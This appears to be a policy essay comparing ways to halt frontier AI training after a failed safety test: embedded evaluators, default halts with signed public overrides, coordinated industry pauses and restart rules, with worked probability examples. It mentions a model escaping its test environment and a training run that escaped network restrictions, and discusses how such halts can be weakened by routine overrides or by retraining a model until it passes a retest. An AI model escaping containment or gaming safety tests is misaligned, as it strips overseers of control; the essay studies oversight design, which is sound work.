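An outside observer can make a halt more credible without having the power to order one. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

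METR has six people in this role at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its October 2026 post *An update on independent evaluators*. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

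Publicity raises the expected loss from ignoring a tripwire by making it more likely that people find out. In the earlier worked example, a developer halted after a true alarm only if continuing brought an additional loss of at least 6. Suppose the developer would lose customers and staff worth 12 if people learned that it had ignored an alarm. If the public has a 30 per cent chance of finding out, the expected loss is 3.6, and the developer carries on. If evaluators raise that chance to 70 per cent, the expected loss is 8.4, and the developer halts.

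Good evaluators can also tell the public when an alarm was false. A developer could then override a false alarm with little damage to its reputation, but would still suffer serious damage for ignoring a true one. This avoids a problem with a fixed penalty for overrides, which has to be low enough to permit justified overrides and is then equally low for unjustified ones.

The argument depends on evaluators being able to publish their important findings in time. Redactions like those in METR's October assessment of Anthropic may protect trade secrets but still leave readers unable to judge whether the company should have halted. A report published a month after a model's release can be used to punish the developer, but it comes too late to prevent the release.

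Evaluators do publish some unwelcome findings. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait later that month, but the timing alone doesn't show that the report caused the decision.

The comparison with banks is limited because a bank examiner works for an agency that can restrict or close the bank, whereas METR's staff can only write reports. Evaluators who need a company's permission may also soften their criticism to keep their access. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues for a law requiring independent monitors at every such company, which would remove some of that dependence. For now, the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors under a voluntary accord.

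### Halts that stand unless someone lifts them

Evaluators' reports have more effect if work has already stopped when people read them, as it would under a halt by default. A stronger version than OpenAI's 30-minute rule, with a public override, could work as follows:

1. The detector sends its result directly to the system that assigns work to the chips, and the run stops.
2. A senior officer may lift the halt by signing a statement that gives the test result and the reason for disregarding it.
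3. The statement goes at once to the board, the regulator and any embedded evaluators.
4. The company publishes it within a week, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
5. The override expires after 14 days unless the officer signs again with new evidence.

No frontier developer has adopted this entire design. The closest published commitment to a public override is OpenAI's promise to say publicly if it loosens its requirements in response to a less careful rival.

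Overriding a halt has to carry a penalty, or the design becomes closer to free judgement. The penalty could be a payment, as in the priced-override example, or a loss of reputation. It could also be personal. An officer who must sign by name and answer questions from legislators may hesitate even if the company would gain from continuing. A payment is easier to set in advance, but it may be too small to deter a company worth a trillion dollars.

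The main danger is that officers will sign overrides routinely. In the earlier example of a single test, 73 per cent of alarms were false. An officer who signed every override without reading it would be right almost three times out of four, and might reasonably conclude that the alarms were a nuisance. Publicity also fades, since newspapers that report the first override may ignore the tenth. Requiring two independent tests to agree would make overrides rarer and more noticeable, although it would miss dangerous models more often. A different person, from outside the product teams, could also review a random sample of past overrides.

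If the alarm concerns biological weapons, a detailed public explanation might also reveal to an attacker what to ask the model. The public version could include only the type of danger and the reasons for doubting the test, while the regulator receives the full explanation.

### When one failed test stops everyone

A default halt is harder to keep if rivals use the time to get ahead. Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme deals with this by extending the pause to rivals doing similar work. Their 2023 paper describes four versions:

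- Developers pause voluntarily, and public pressure is the only thing that holds them to it.
- Developers sign an agreement that says when they will all pause.
- Developers hire the same auditor, which tests all their models and tells them when to pause.
- A law requires them to test their models and to pause after a failure.

In a collective pause, each developer loses less by halting because no other participant gains a lead. The pause could also remove developers' excuse that a less careful company would win if they stopped. Companies outside the pause would still gain a lead, which is one reason Amodei's plan moves from coordination among companies in democracies to coordination between governments.

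However, false alarms cause more needless pauses when one developer's alarm stops all the others. Suppose five developers each test one safe model, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 23 per cent. If each developer paused only for its own alarm, a round of testing would cause an average of 0.25 needless pauses. If one alarm stopped all five, the average would be about 1.1, more than four times as many.

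Sharing the pause also changes developers' incentives for testing. A developer whose failed test would stop four competitors may face their anger as well as its own losses, so it has more reason to choose easy tests. A developer that has fallen behind may prefer harder tests, since a pause would hold back the leaders while it caught up on work the pause did not cover. Putting a shared auditor in charge of the tests would reduce both problems.

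Competition law is the other obstacle, and the four versions carry different risks. A company that reads about a rival's failed test and independently decides to pause has made no agreement. A signed contract to pause is the riskiest, because it is an explicit agreement between competitors to restrict output. Using a shared auditor might not solve the problem, since a court could find that the companies were coordinating through the auditor.

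A legal requirement to pause is the safest version, because companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves. Governments could also exempt safety pauses from competition law, perhaps on condition that a regulator confirmed the failed test and limited how long the pause could last. These conditions would protect customers if companies tried to use a pause to keep prices high. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

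### How the designs compare

| Design | Speed | Resistance to pressure | False alarms | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed waiting period | Starts when training ends | Strong on length, weaker on which models count | Holds up every qualifying model, but briefly | Automatic, even if the model is dangerous |
| Outside decider | Hours to months, depending on procedure | Removed from profits but exposed to politics | Officials can dismiss them | An official's decision |
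| Embedded evaluators | No halt of their own, and reports take time | Depends on their right to publish | Experts can explain them publicly | The developer's decision |
| Default halt with override | Seconds to minutes | Depends on what the override costs | Quick to lift, but signing can become routine | A named person's signature |
| Coordinated pause | As fast as developers can notify each other | Reduces the fear of losing to rivals | One can stop the whole industry | Shared safety thresholds |

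The slowest designs suit dangers that develop over weeks. If a model's biology scores are rising steadily, a regulator has time to study them. A model that is escaping from its test environment needs a response within minutes, and only the default halt is that fast. The designs can also support each other. Evaluators can check that a waiting period began when the company said it did, and a regulator can decide whether to extend it.

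### Why the restart rule matters as much as the trigger

A halt protects people only if it begins and then lasts until someone has dealt with the danger. The chance of protection is therefore the chance that a halt begins multiplied by the chance that, once begun, it lasts long enough. Suppose one developer's tripwire stops work after 95 per cent of true alarms, but managers lift half of these halts too early. This protects people after 47.5 per cent of true alarms. Another developer's tripwire stops work after only 60 per cent of true alarms, but 90 per cent of its halts last long enough, so it protects people more often, after 54 per cent of true alarms.

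Managers also face the most pressure when deciding whether to restart. A manager who stops a run on Monday may lose little by Tuesday, but each further week adds to the losses and gives rivals more time. By the second month, the managers may have convinced themselves that the test result that prompted the halt was a fluke.

A rule that lets work restart once a model passes a retest can let dangerous models through if it is carelessly written. The test in the earlier example missed 10 per cent of dangerous models. If a developer may repeat that test and each attempt is independent, a dangerous model has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A developer might also train the model on similar questions until it passes, without making it safer. A restart rule should therefore limit the number of retests, use questions that the developer hasn't seen, and require some change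 to the model or its safeguards after a confirmed alarm.

A restart rule that is too strict brings back the losses from false alarms. Suppose a quick, reliable second test ended false halts in a tenth of the time, reducing the loss from each one from 10 to 1. The rigid rule in the earlier example would then be worthwhile with up to about 98 per cent of alarms false, instead of 80 per cent. A developer that can clear false alarms quickly can therefore use a much more sensitive tripwire.

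The second test has to be accurate, though. If half of all alarms are false, the rigid rule gains an average of 15 per alarm, and a perfect second test raises this to 19.5. If the second test wrongly clears one in five true alarms, the gain falls to about 15.4, which removes nearly all the advantage of quick clearance.

Who decides whether to restart the work also matters. Anthropic's training delay ends when its own managers are satisfied with their progress. At the other extreme, OpenAI will never resume the run that escaped its network restrictions in September, which avoids arguments about restarting but would be far too drastic a response to most alarms. Medical trials offer a middle course, because their monitoring boards are independent of the researchers who want to continue. An AI developer could let any one of several people stop a run but require an outside evaluator to agree before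 it resumed. It would have to set a deadline for the evaluator's answer and decide beforehand whether the work could restart if the evaluator missed it.
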